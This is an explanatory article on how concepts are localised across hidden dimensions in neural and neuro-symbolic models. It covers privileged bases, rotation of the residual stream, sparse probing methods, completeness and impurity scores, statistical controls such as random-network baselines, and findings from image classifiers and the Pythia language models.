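# How concepts are localised across hidden dimensions in neural and neuro-symbolic models

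## What does it mean for a concept to occupy only some hidden dimensions?

Localisation concerns where a trained artificial neural network holds a concept. The network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each position in that list is a *hidden dimension*. A *concept* is a property that an input may have and a person can label, such as "red", "plural subject" or "text in French". A concept is *localised* if a few hidden dimensions carry it and *distributed* if many do.

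If single dimensions carry meaning, a researcher can learn about a network by examining them one at a time, or by switching one off and seeing what the network loses. Otherwise, these methods reveal no more than they would if applied to random mixtures of dimensions.

Some researchers use "concept" more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies the term to any distinct, reusable unit of information, including units people have no word for. But the narrower sense is the practical one, because counting the dimensions behind a concept requires people to label examples with and without it.

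### A network with two hidden dimensions

A toy network receives pictures of coloured shapes and has to flag red squares. Its first layer has two hidden dimensions, $(h_1, h_2)$, each encoding one concept. The first is 1 if the shape is red and 0 if it is blue, and the second is 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. A red square becomes (1, 1), a red circle (1, 0), a blue square (0, 1) and a blue circle (0, 0).

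Next comes a block with a single neuron, which computes

$$n = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 1).$$

Replacing negative values with zero is a *nonlinearity* called ReLU. For a red square $n$ is 1, and for everything else it is 0. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses *neuron* only for a value taken just after a nonlinearity that acts on each number separately, and calls all other values "units" or "dimensions". Other authors call any hidden dimension a neuron, which causes a lot of confusion because neurons in the narrower sense behave differently from other dimensions.

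The block adds its result to the existing pair of numbers instead of replacing them. Suppose it adds $n$ to both. The red square moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2), and the other pictures stay where they were. A running vector of this sort, to which every block adds its output, is a *residual stream*. It is the backbone of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the habit of analysing transformers this way goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In a real transformer two sorts of block take turns. Attention blocks move information between the words of a text, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each word separately. After layer $\ell$ the stream is the starting vector plus everything added since:

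$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k).$$

The toy block is an MLP with one neuron. Real ones usually have many more neurons than the stream has dimensions.

A *direction* is a weighted combination of hidden dimensions. With two dimensions, the weights (1, 0) select only the first, while (0.71, 0.71) mix both equally. In a well-known example from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Gender is a direction in this space, and researchers don't expect it to occupy a single dimension. Because every neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, the next layer can use a concept that combines several dimensions as easily as one that lies on a single dimension.

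### Turning the axes

Now rotate the toy network's two numbers by 45 degrees. The concept "red", which lay along (1, 0), lies along (0.71, 0.71).

| Picture | Original numbers | Rotated numbers | "Red" score, weights (1, 0) on the original | "Red" score, weights (0.71, 0.71) on the rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1 |
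| Blue square | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, separates red from blue perfectly both before and after the rotation. If it can use only one coordinate, it works only on the original numbers. After the rotation, the first coordinate is 0 for both the red square and the blue circle, and the second is 0.71 for both the red circle and the blue square. The rotation loses no information and preserves every distance between pictures, but identifying red now takes two dimensions instead of one.

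The rotation also had the opposite effect on the sum $h_1 + h_2$, which the neuron depends on. The sum used to involve both coordinates, but it is now just the second coordinate times 1.41. So a rotation changes which quantities line up with an axis.

The rest of the network can carry on as before, provided somebody adjusts its weights. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the rule for a transformer. If a rotation $Q$ turns the stream $h$ into $hQ$, replace each weight matrix $W$ that takes the stream as input by $Q^\top W$. Then

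$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW,$$

because $QQ^\top$ is the identity. In the toy network the neuron's input weights change from (1, 1) to (0, 1.41), and $n$ comes out the same for every picture. The paper confirms the equality numerically to about $10^{-14}$, which is the rounding error of the arithmetic. The one obstacle is the normalisation step that rescales the stream before each block, since some versions of it treat coordinates individually.

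The number of dimensions that "red" occupies is undefined without a fixed set of axes. If the axes are fixed only by how the numbers happen to be stored in memory, the count describes only that storage arrangement.

### Why some coordinates are special

The choice of axes matters for neurons because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1), so the second neuron's output is −1 instead of 0. Adjusting the neighbouring weights cannot generally fix this, so a network cannot replace its neurons with arbitrary mixtures of them and still compute the same function.

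Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a *privileged basis*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that asking whether a single dimension is interpretable makes sense only where the basis is privileged. The paper adds that a privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. A network may still spread concepts across neurons, for instance through superposition, in which it stores more features than it has dimensions.

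The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, and in theory its coordinates are arbitrary. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves this for an idealised class of networks by showing that two of them can compute the same function, and have streams that are linear transformations of each other at every layer, without sharing a single coordinate. If the axes are arbitrary, each coordinate of a $d$-dimensional stream should hold about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a typical concept's magnitude, which is under 3% for 1,280 dimensions.

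Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the theory on a language model with 200 million parameters. They gave it a normalisation step that ignores the choice of axes, then rotated all its weights at random. The rotation barely changed the model's error, and changed it less than training from a different random seed did. The theory therefore holds for running the model. But in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which would not appear if the axes had been chosen at random.

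Earlier researchers had ruled out normalisation as the cause of the privileged basis and found strong evidence against rounding error, so they suspected Adam. This is the usual training algorithm, and it rescales the update to each weight separately, which makes training depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and the privileged basis did not appear. The model is small, but replacing the suspected cause is a more direct test than eliminating the alternatives.

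A coordinate with extreme values does not necessarily have an interpretable meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that the same axes recur in independently trained networks from the claim that an axis matches an interpretable property. People often conflate the two when they call an axis "privileged". The researchers tested both claims on the residual streams of 12 language models. To compare two models, they paired each dimension of one with the best-correlated dimension of the other, using one set of sentences to choose the pairs and another to score them. They then repeated the comparison with randomly rotated axes.

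The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. Matches with linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, also got worse, by 0.018 to 0.054 on average. The best rotation found, however, did far better than the model's own axes. A coordinate of the residual stream is therefore a slightly better place to look for a concept than a random direction, but a much worse one than a direction chosen for the purpose. Most of this small advantage over random directions arises during training, since in newly initialised models it was too small to distinguish from zero.

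The number of dimensions a concept occupies depends on where in the model they are counted. The architecture makes this number meaningful for neurons, but in the residual stream it mostly reflects the angle between the concept's direction and axes that training has only weakly favoured.

### Three things that "sparse" can mean

Researchers call a representation *sparse* when few of its dimensions matter, but they differ in which dimensions they count. Some count the dimensions that carry a given concept, some count those active for a given input, and others count those the network needs for a given behaviour. Only the first count measures localisation, and a low value on one count implies little about the others.

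*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses some codes for coloured shapes that show the difference well. They come from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on coding in the brain. In one code, each of the 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes has its own unit. Any picture activates exactly one unit, but the concept "black" takes four, one for each black shape. A later neuron that must respond only to black circles and white triangles depends on two.

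| Code | Units | Active per picture | Units that carry "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per combination | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| One unit per colour and one per shape | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| An arbitrary four-bit pattern per combination | 4 | 0 to 4 | up to 4 |

From the top row to the middle row, activity per picture doubles, but the number of units representing "black" falls to one. Using quiet units as a sign of localisation would therefore wrongly rank the top row as more localised than the middle row. In the bottom row, a linear classifier cannot, in general, recover the colour.

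The count per behaviour needs a different kind of evidence. In the code with one unit per combination, a linear classifier can easily detect "red" by combining units that stand for something else, but Olah remarks that it would be odd to say the code has a feature for red. To find out which dimensions a behaviour depends on, researchers have to change them and observe the effect. One method is *ablation*, in which they set chosen dimensions to zero or to their average and see what the network can no longer do.

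A fourth usage concerns sparsity over combinations of input variables, not hidden dimensions. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) use "symbolic concept" to mean a set of input variables that affects the output only when all are present, such as the words "green" and "hand" in "he is a green hand". Only about 20 to 80 of these sets matter for any one input. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) state in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that sparse features in the intermediate layers do not cause this sparsity.

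### Local and distributed codes

The contrast between localised and distributed concepts is older than deep learning. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) defined a *local* representation (later also called *localist*) as one in which each entity has its own computing element. They defined a *distributed* representation as one in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element helps represent many entities. People often forget the second condition. A concept spread over fifty neurons that do nothing else would meet only the first, and would have none of the properties that interested Hinton and his colleagues.

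Generalisation is the most important of those properties. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" uses many of the same units, the network's predictions about gorillas change too, without any extra mechanism. In a local code, the gorilla unit would stay as it was. The same overlap causes errors, known as interference, when two concepts are unrelated.

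To represent "chimpanzees like onions", these authors use one group of units for whoever does the liking and another for whatever is liked, with a distributed pattern inside each group. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A concept can therefore be confined to one part of a network without being assigned to a particular unit.

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) takes single units to correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. On this view, no single unit represents "table", though a pattern of activity across several units might well do so.

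"Distributed" is now used loosely. As Olah notes, it sometimes means only that a local code has been rotated relative to the axes, as "red" was in the toy network, and rotating the axes back undoes this. But when a code packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own coordinate.

### Where neuro-symbolic models put their symbols

A *neuro-symbolic model* combines learned neural perception with explicit symbols, rules or programs. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) call concepts a natural link between learning and reasoning, because rules can be built from them.

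A standard example is adding handwritten digits. The model receives two images, say of a 3 and a 5. A neural network produces ten numbers for each image, the probabilities that it shows a 0, a 1 and so on up to 9. A fixed rule then does the arithmetic. If the network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and the second a 100% chance of being a 5, the rule returns 8 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.1. Because the rule needs no training, the network has to learn only to recognise digits.

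The designer of such a model must decide how to represent the symbol "3" in the vector that passes from the network to the rule. One option, just described, is to give each symbol its own named unit. Concept bottleneck models, which force a prediction to pass through a layer of named concepts, also work this way, and Lee and colleagues liken them to early localist networks. Named units form the strictest kind of privileged basis. The rule uses the fourth number as the probability of a 3, so rotating the ten numbers without changing the rule would produce nonsense.

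The other option is to represent each symbol as a pattern over the whole vector, so that rules apply algebra to patterns instead of looking up single units. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* showed how to do this for a variable and its value, such as "left digit" and "3". Each unit holds the product of one feature of the variable and one feature of the value, and several pairs can be added together over the same units. Vector symbolic architectures, which combine long vectors by fixed algebraic operations, follow the same idea. These models are designed so that no single unit represents "3".

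Either choice determines where concepts are represented only in the layer that connects the network to the symbolic component. In the digit model, the ten named units fix the position of "3" in that layer. The layers beneath them, which turn pixels into digits, are an ordinary neural network, and training may produce a representation of "3" along any direction in those layers.

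## How can one measure how many dimensions a concept needs?

When a concept's location was learned in training rather than chosen by a designer, researchers look for it by *probing*. They record a layer's *activations*, the values of its hidden dimensions, for inputs with and without the concept, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. A classifier that uses the whole layer shows only whether the concept is there. A *k-sparse probe* is a linear classifier that can use at most $k$ dimensions, so training probes with different values of $k$ shows how many dimensions the concept needs. Several later studies follow the version of this method that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) described for language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*.

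### Building the probe

The first step is to collect labelled examples, and the choice of negative examples determines what the probe detects. If the concept is "politician" and the negative examples are names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will pass the test. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to any person will pass, because few random words name people. For concepts that belong to a whole passage, such as "text in French", one must also decide how to combine a neuron's activations across the passage. Gurnee and colleagues averaged them, so they could not distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns.

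The second step is to choose the $k$ dimensions. Nobody can try every subset, since a layer of 8,192 neurons has nearly 190 trillion subsets of four. Most methods therefore score each dimension and keep the top $k$. The simplest score is the *mean difference*, the average activation on the positive examples $P$ minus the average on the negative examples $N$:

$$s_j = \bar{x}_j^{P} - \bar{x}_j^{N},$$

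where the bars mark the two averages for dimension $j$. A large difference of either sign counts. This takes almost no computing time, but it judges each dimension alone. If two dimensions duplicate each other, both rank highly, although the second adds nothing to the first.

An *L1-regularised* probe accounts for such overlaps. It is trained on all the dimensions with a penalty proportional to the sum of its absolute weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The remaining nonzero weights determine the ranking. *Adaptive thresholding* repeats this kind of selection. It trains a probe on many dimensions, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest, and continues until only one is left. A single run gives results for the whole range of $k$.

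The most expensive option is exact optimisation. With $x_i$ for the activations on example $i$ and $y_i = \pm 1$ for its label, it looks for the weights $\beta$ and offset $b$ that solve

$$\min_{\beta,\, b} \; \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(\beta \cdot x_i + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \beta \rVert_0 \le k,$$

where $\lVert \beta \rVert_0$ counts the non-zero weights. The algorithm builds an ever tighter lower bound on the loss and stops when the best subset found so far meets it, which proves that no other subset does better. This is practical only for small $k$.

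Whatever the ranking method, the third step is to train a new probe on the chosen dimensions, because weights that suited a larger set are usually wrong for a smaller one. The researcher then scores this probe on new examples. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) states in its protocol that the ranking must not use those examples either. Among 8,192 dimensions of pure noise, for example, the one with the largest mean difference across 100 examples will typically separate those same examples with about 65% accuracy by chance.

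Gurnee and colleagues compared the rankings on more than 100 concepts in seven language models. They scored probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it detects). The figures are averages over models and concepts, using the best layer for each.

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
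|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact optimisation | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The exact method does not always score highest, partly because it often hit its one-minute time limit, but the differences between the three non-random methods are small. I am more concerned about the top row, where eight neurons picked at random reach 0.755. A decent score at $k = 8$ is therefore weak evidence that the eight chosen neurons are special.

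The best ranking also depends on the data. In the table, mean difference does better at $k = 1$ and L1 weights do better from $k = 4$. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated the comparison with concepts that tend to occur together. There, L1 weights did better at small $k$, and mean difference generally overtook them between $k = 5$ and $k = 10$. A study whose conclusion rests on one or two dimensions should therefore try both rankings.

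### Reading the curve

The last step is to plot accuracy against $k$. A made-up example shows what the curve adds to a single score. A layer has sixteen dimensions, and half of all inputs have the concept. The layer's vector shifts by $+w$ when the concept is present and by $-w$ when it is absent, and each dimension has its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

The best probe on a subset $S$ of the dimensions weights each one by its entry in $w$, adds them up and checks whether the sum is positive. The sum has a mean of $\pm\lVert w_S \rVert^2$ and a standard deviation of $\lVert w_S \rVert$, where $\lVert w_S \rVert$ is the length of the part of $w$ that lies in $S$. Its mean is therefore $\lVert w_S \rVert$ standard deviations from the threshold, and the probe's accuracy is

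$$\Phi(\lVert w_S \rVert),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

In a concentrated code, $w$ has a single entry of 2 and fifteen zeros. In a spread code, all sixteen entries are 0.5. Both vectors have length 2, since $\sqrt{16 \times 0.25} = 2$.

| k | Concentrated code | Spread code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% |
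| 8 | 98% | 92% |
| 16 | 98% | 98% |

The full probes perform equally well on the concentrated and spread codes, and only the curves differ. The spread code is a rotation of the concentrated one, and this kind of noise is the same in every direction, so any measure that ignores the axes must give the same result for both.

Sometimes researchers want one number instead of a curve. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) uses the smallest $k$ whose probe reaches 95% of the full probe's accuracy. Baker studies an image generator and counts features of a sparse autoencoder (a second model that rewrites a layer's vector as a few active features from a large learned dictionary), but the rule works equally well for hidden dimensions. It gives 1 for the concentrated code and 9 for the spread code. A 99% threshold would raise the second count to 14, so counts are comparable only if they use the same threshold. Rare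 concepts cause a worse problem. If only 5% of the examples have the concept, a probe that always predicts "absent" is 95% accurate and passes at $k = 1$. Balancing the examples or using F1 instead of accuracy avoids this.

### Completeness

*Completeness* measures how localised a concept is without using a threshold. It is one of the three scores in the DCI framework (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. *DCI-ES* (2022), which extends DCI, explains completeness in terms of the number of variables needed to capture one underlying property of the data.

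To compute it, train a model to predict the concept from all $n$ dimensions and extract a measure of each dimension's importance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) mentions two sources for this: the absolute weights of an L1-regularised model, or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Dividing each importance by the total gives shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The score for one concept, which *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) also writes out, is one minus the normalised entropy of these shares:

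$$C = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log_n p_j.$$

In the concentrated code, one share is 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is zero and $C = 1$. In the spread code, every share is 1/16. Since $\log_{16}(1/16) = -1$, the sum is −1 and $C = 0$.

The score depends on the width of the layer. If sixteen dimensions share a concept equally, $C$ is 0 in a layer of 16 dimensions but $1 - \log_{1024} 16 = 0.6$ in a layer of 1,024. To compare layers of different widths, one can convert the score into an effective number of dimensions, $n^{1-C}$, where $n$ is the layer's width. This gives 16 for both layers.

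Many small importances can also distort the completeness score. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) raises this objection to the related disentanglement score, which measures how few concepts each dimension serves. A dimension that reflects one concept well and all others equally poorly should score highly, but many small, equal importances produce a large entropy, which lowers the score. Completeness uses the same arithmetic. If one dimension out of 1,024 has half the importance and the others share the rest equally, $C$ is only 0.4, the same as if 64 dimensions carried the concept equally. L1-regularised weights reduce the problem by setting most of the small importances to zero.

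Completeness also does not measure how accurately the dimensions predict the concept. A dimension that predicts a concept barely better than chance gets the maximum completeness score of 1 if no other dimension helps predict it. The framework therefore measures prediction error separately, as informativeness.

### Scores for named concept units

In a concept bottleneck model, the designer assigns each concept its own unit, but information about the concept may also end up in other units. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) proposes two scores to measure this. Both use AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

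The *oracle impurity score* looks for extra information in single units. For $m$ concepts, train a small network to predict concept $j$ from unit $i$ for every pair, and put the AUCs in an $m \times m$ matrix $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$. Then build a second matrix, $\pi(c, c)$, by using the true labels as the inputs. The score is the scaled distance between them:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{m} \lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \rVert_F,$$

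where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The scaling keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose "red" and "square" are independent, so the true label for "red" predicts "square" with an AUC of 0.5. If the "red" unit predicts "square" with an AUC of 0.8 and everything else matches, the score is 0.3. But if red objects are usually square, so that the true label also reaches 0.8, the score is 0. The second matrix thus corrects for real correlations between concepts. The score does not distinguish extra information from missing information, because it squares the differences.

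The *niche impurity score* looks for information spread over several units. The niche of concept $j$ is the set of units whose absolute correlation with it exceeds a threshold $\beta$. A classifier tries to predict the concept from the units outside the niche, and its AUC is the niche impurity $\text{NI}_j(\beta)$. The score averages this over all concepts and all thresholds:

$$\text{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{NI}_j(\beta)\, d\beta.$$

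A score of about 0.5 is supposed to mean that units outside the niches hold no useful information, and a score of 1 is supposed to mean that the information is spread over many units.

The formula itself causes a difficulty because it counts ordinary mistakes as impurity. If the concepts are independent and each unit gives the right yes-or-no answer for its concept 90% of the time, each unit has a correlation of 0.8 with its concept. Once $\beta$ passes 0.8, the unit drops out of its own concept's niche, and the classifier can use it to reach an AUC of 0.9. The score is then $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$, even though no unit contains information about another concept.

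Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found more serious defects in practice. They tested the niche score on "hard" bottleneck models, which train the part that predicts concepts separately from the part that uses them, and pass only a 0 or a 1 for each concept between the two. These models should have no leakage, meaning that a unit should carry no information beyond the concept it is named for, yet the niche score was high on every dataset. When they compared pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy, the score also tended to be lower for the model with more leakage.

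The first result is stronger, since the second rests on only three pairs. The first does assume that hard models are free of leakage. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, write that leakage affects hard concepts too, yet they still list both impurity scores as ways to quantify it. But in the models that Parisini and colleagues call hard, the two parts train separately, so neither can adapt to the other.

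The oracle score was also well above zero for hard models, and it varied a lot when the researchers recomputed it for the same model, because each computation trains new networks. They propose comparing mutual information instead, which measures how much information one variable gives about another. One of their scores measures how much more information the units give about the correct answer to the task than the true concept labels do. Across eight datasets, this score's correlation with the damage done by replacing predicted concepts with true ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for the oracle score.

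### What a good score can hide

A probe may find information that the model never uses. It may also succeed without finding anything that should count as a representation of the concept, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) warns. In that paper's tests, neurons detected particular word pairs with a mean AUC of 0.988, although no neuron was specific to any of the pairs. This is partly because the task, created by Gurnee and colleagues, contrasts a pair such as "social security" only with pairs that share one of its words. A neuron that also responds to hundreds of unrelated phrases can easily pass, because the test includes none of those phrases.

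A small $k$ shows that a few dimensions are enough, but not how many others also carry the concept. If all sixteen dimensions of the concentrated code contained the same value, including the noise, the best single dimension would still give 98% accuracy and adding others would change nothing. The curve would be flat from $k = 1$, just like the original. To find the redundant copies, a researcher has to remove the chosen dimension, probe again, and repeat until the accuracy falls.

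Correlated concepts also inflate scores. If 90% of red shapes are squares and 90% of blue shapes are circles, a neuron that responds only to squares detects "red" with 90% accuracy, even though it carries no information about colour beyond the correlation with shape. Testing it on equal numbers of red and blue squares would reveal this, because its accuracy would fall to chance.

A curve that rises slowly is ambiguous too. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player". A model might have one neuron each for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". The probe would do poorly at $k = 1$ and well at $k = 3$, as it would if three neurons jointly represented a single concept.

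### The dead salmon and its controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks is prone to false findings, because probes and other common methods produce plausible results even for networks with random weights. It compares this to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The paper recommends running the entire analysis on a system that cannot contain the supposed mechanism, and accepting only findings that exceed what the analysis produces there.

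The easiest such control is to shuffle the labels. This leaves the activations intact but destroys their connection with the concept, so any remaining accuracy above chance comes from luck or a mistake in the procedure. The shuffling has to happen before the dimensions are ranked, or the control won't account for the luck of choosing the best of thousands.

Random networks address a different worry, that the information was in the input all along. The test builds $B$ copies of the network with random weights, probes each one, and computes

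$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of random copy $b$. A small $\hat{p}$ means that random networks rarely do as well. Twenty copies are enough to get below the conventional 0.05.

The test compared probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, with probes on 100 copies that had random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is available from the words themselves and random layers preserve it. Only the improvement over the random copies can therefore be attributed to training.

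To test localisation itself, which neither control does, a researcher can rotate the activations at random and rerun the sparse probe. Because a rotation leaves the full probe's accuracy unchanged, any change at small $k$ is due to the axes. In the sixteen-dimensional example, the best single dimension after a random rotation typically gives about 85%. The concentrated code's 98% is well above this baseline, while the spread code's 69% is well below it because perfectly even spreading is unusual. The baseline depends on width and would be about 58% with 1,024 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar control with random mixtures of neurons, and the original neurons did better.

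Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, combines several controls in a study of a model trained on computer code. To find the neurons for Python's "for" loop, Wilam compares prompts that contain a real loop with prompts that use the word "for" in another role, such as in a comment. This excludes neurons that respond only to the word. Wilam shuffles the labels of the two sets to get a threshold that the real result must exceed. Wilam also generates the prompts twice and uses the disagreement between the two versions as a unit of noise. A response counts as concentrated only if, compared with an untrained network, the top 5% of neurons account for a larger share of it by more than three of these units, and the two versions agree better.

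None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe found. Ablating the chosen dimensions tests this directly. If the model gets worse only at tasks that need the concept, that is good evidence that it does. If ablation has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because other dimensions may carry the same information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still copies $X$, so someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. But setting either unit to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which reveals that the unit has an effect. Giving a unit the value it would have had on a different input can therefore expose a dependence that ablation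 misses. Two interventions are enough here because the copies are known in advance. In a large network, where a backup may operate only in some contexts, finding the right interventions is an unsolved problem.

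## How few dimensions carry a concept in ordinary networks?

In networks whose designers assigned no concepts to particular units, a single neuron is often enough to detect a concept fairly well. Other concepts take a handful of neurons, and researchers have found at least one that takes about a thousand. The first evidence came from image classifiers. More recent work on language models also tests whether the model uses these neurons.

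### Image networks, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 Bau and colleagues introduced *network dissection*, which compares every unit of an image classifier with a long list of labelled concepts. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, describe how it works. The method needs images with a label on every pixel, and Bau and colleagues assembled a dataset of them called Broden, which covers colours, textures, objects and scenes. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, each unit produces a map of values instead of a single number. Dissection enlarges this map to the size of the image and keeps the places where the unit's value is in its top 0.5% for the whole dataset. If $A$ is the set of pixels it keeps and $L$ is the set of pixels with the concept's label, the unit's score for that concept is

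$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A \cup L|},$$

the area the two sets share divided by the area they cover together. A unit counts as interpretable if it scores above 0.05 for some concept. This is a lenient standard. If the unit and the concept each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only ten. A variant in Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* applies the method to a scene classifier and uses a second network to label the pixels.

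Dissection can show that a unit matches a concept, but not how many units are needed to represent the concept. Frankle and Bau used it to test whether such matches depend on a network having more weights than it needs. They examined the 2,048 units in the last group of layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They removed 20% of the network's weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, retrained the network and repeated the cycle. This removes connections but no units, so the number of units that could match a concept stays the same.

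Accuracy, the number of interpretable units and the number of concepts they matched all held steady until only 16.8% of the weights were left, then fell together. Even with 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Each round of retraining started from weights saved early in training, so those weights probably already determined much of the assignment of concepts to units. Pruning did not make the network more interpretable, which is evidence against the idea that surplus weights obscure a more interpretable structure.

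Units that match concepts may still account for only a small part of what a layer represents. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons, and user study participants found the components easier to interpret. At least in AlexNet, much of the information lies along directions that combine many neurons.

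### Sparse probes on language models, 2023

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for concepts in ten categories, including human languages, programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. As the comparison of ranking methods showed, probes that use eight well-chosen neurons perform only slightly better on average than probes that use one. But this average combines concepts that the models represent in very different ways.

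Properties of a whole passage, such as its language, were the most localised. The researchers found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that were active on nearly every word of French text and almost nowhere else. Another neuron responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting the relevant kind of text but barely affected other text. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model raised the loss (the prediction error) on French by 8% on average, while removing one neuron from the largest model raised it by only 0.2%.

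The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smallest, so it has far more that could serve as backups. The small effect shows that the large model depends less on the French neuron, not that the neuron is a poor detector. The neurons also matched human concepts imperfectly. The French neuron responded to French names in English text, and many of the programming-language neurons were inactive inside code comments.

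It took several neurons to represent a two-word phrase such as "social security". In one layer of the 1-billion-parameter model, three neurons all responded to this phrase, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. The sum works because few other phrases activate more than one of the three neurons. If each neuron has an activation of 1 for "social security" and for its own separate set of other phrases, the sum is 3 for "social security" and 1 for each of those other phrases.

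Falsehood was at the other extreme. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for whether a factual statement had a false ending, accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. They suspect that the probe had detected a general reaction to unexpected words rather than a representation of falsehood. When a probe needs many neurons (a large $k$), the layer may therefore not represent the concept at all, and the probe may be combining many weakly related signals as a substitute.

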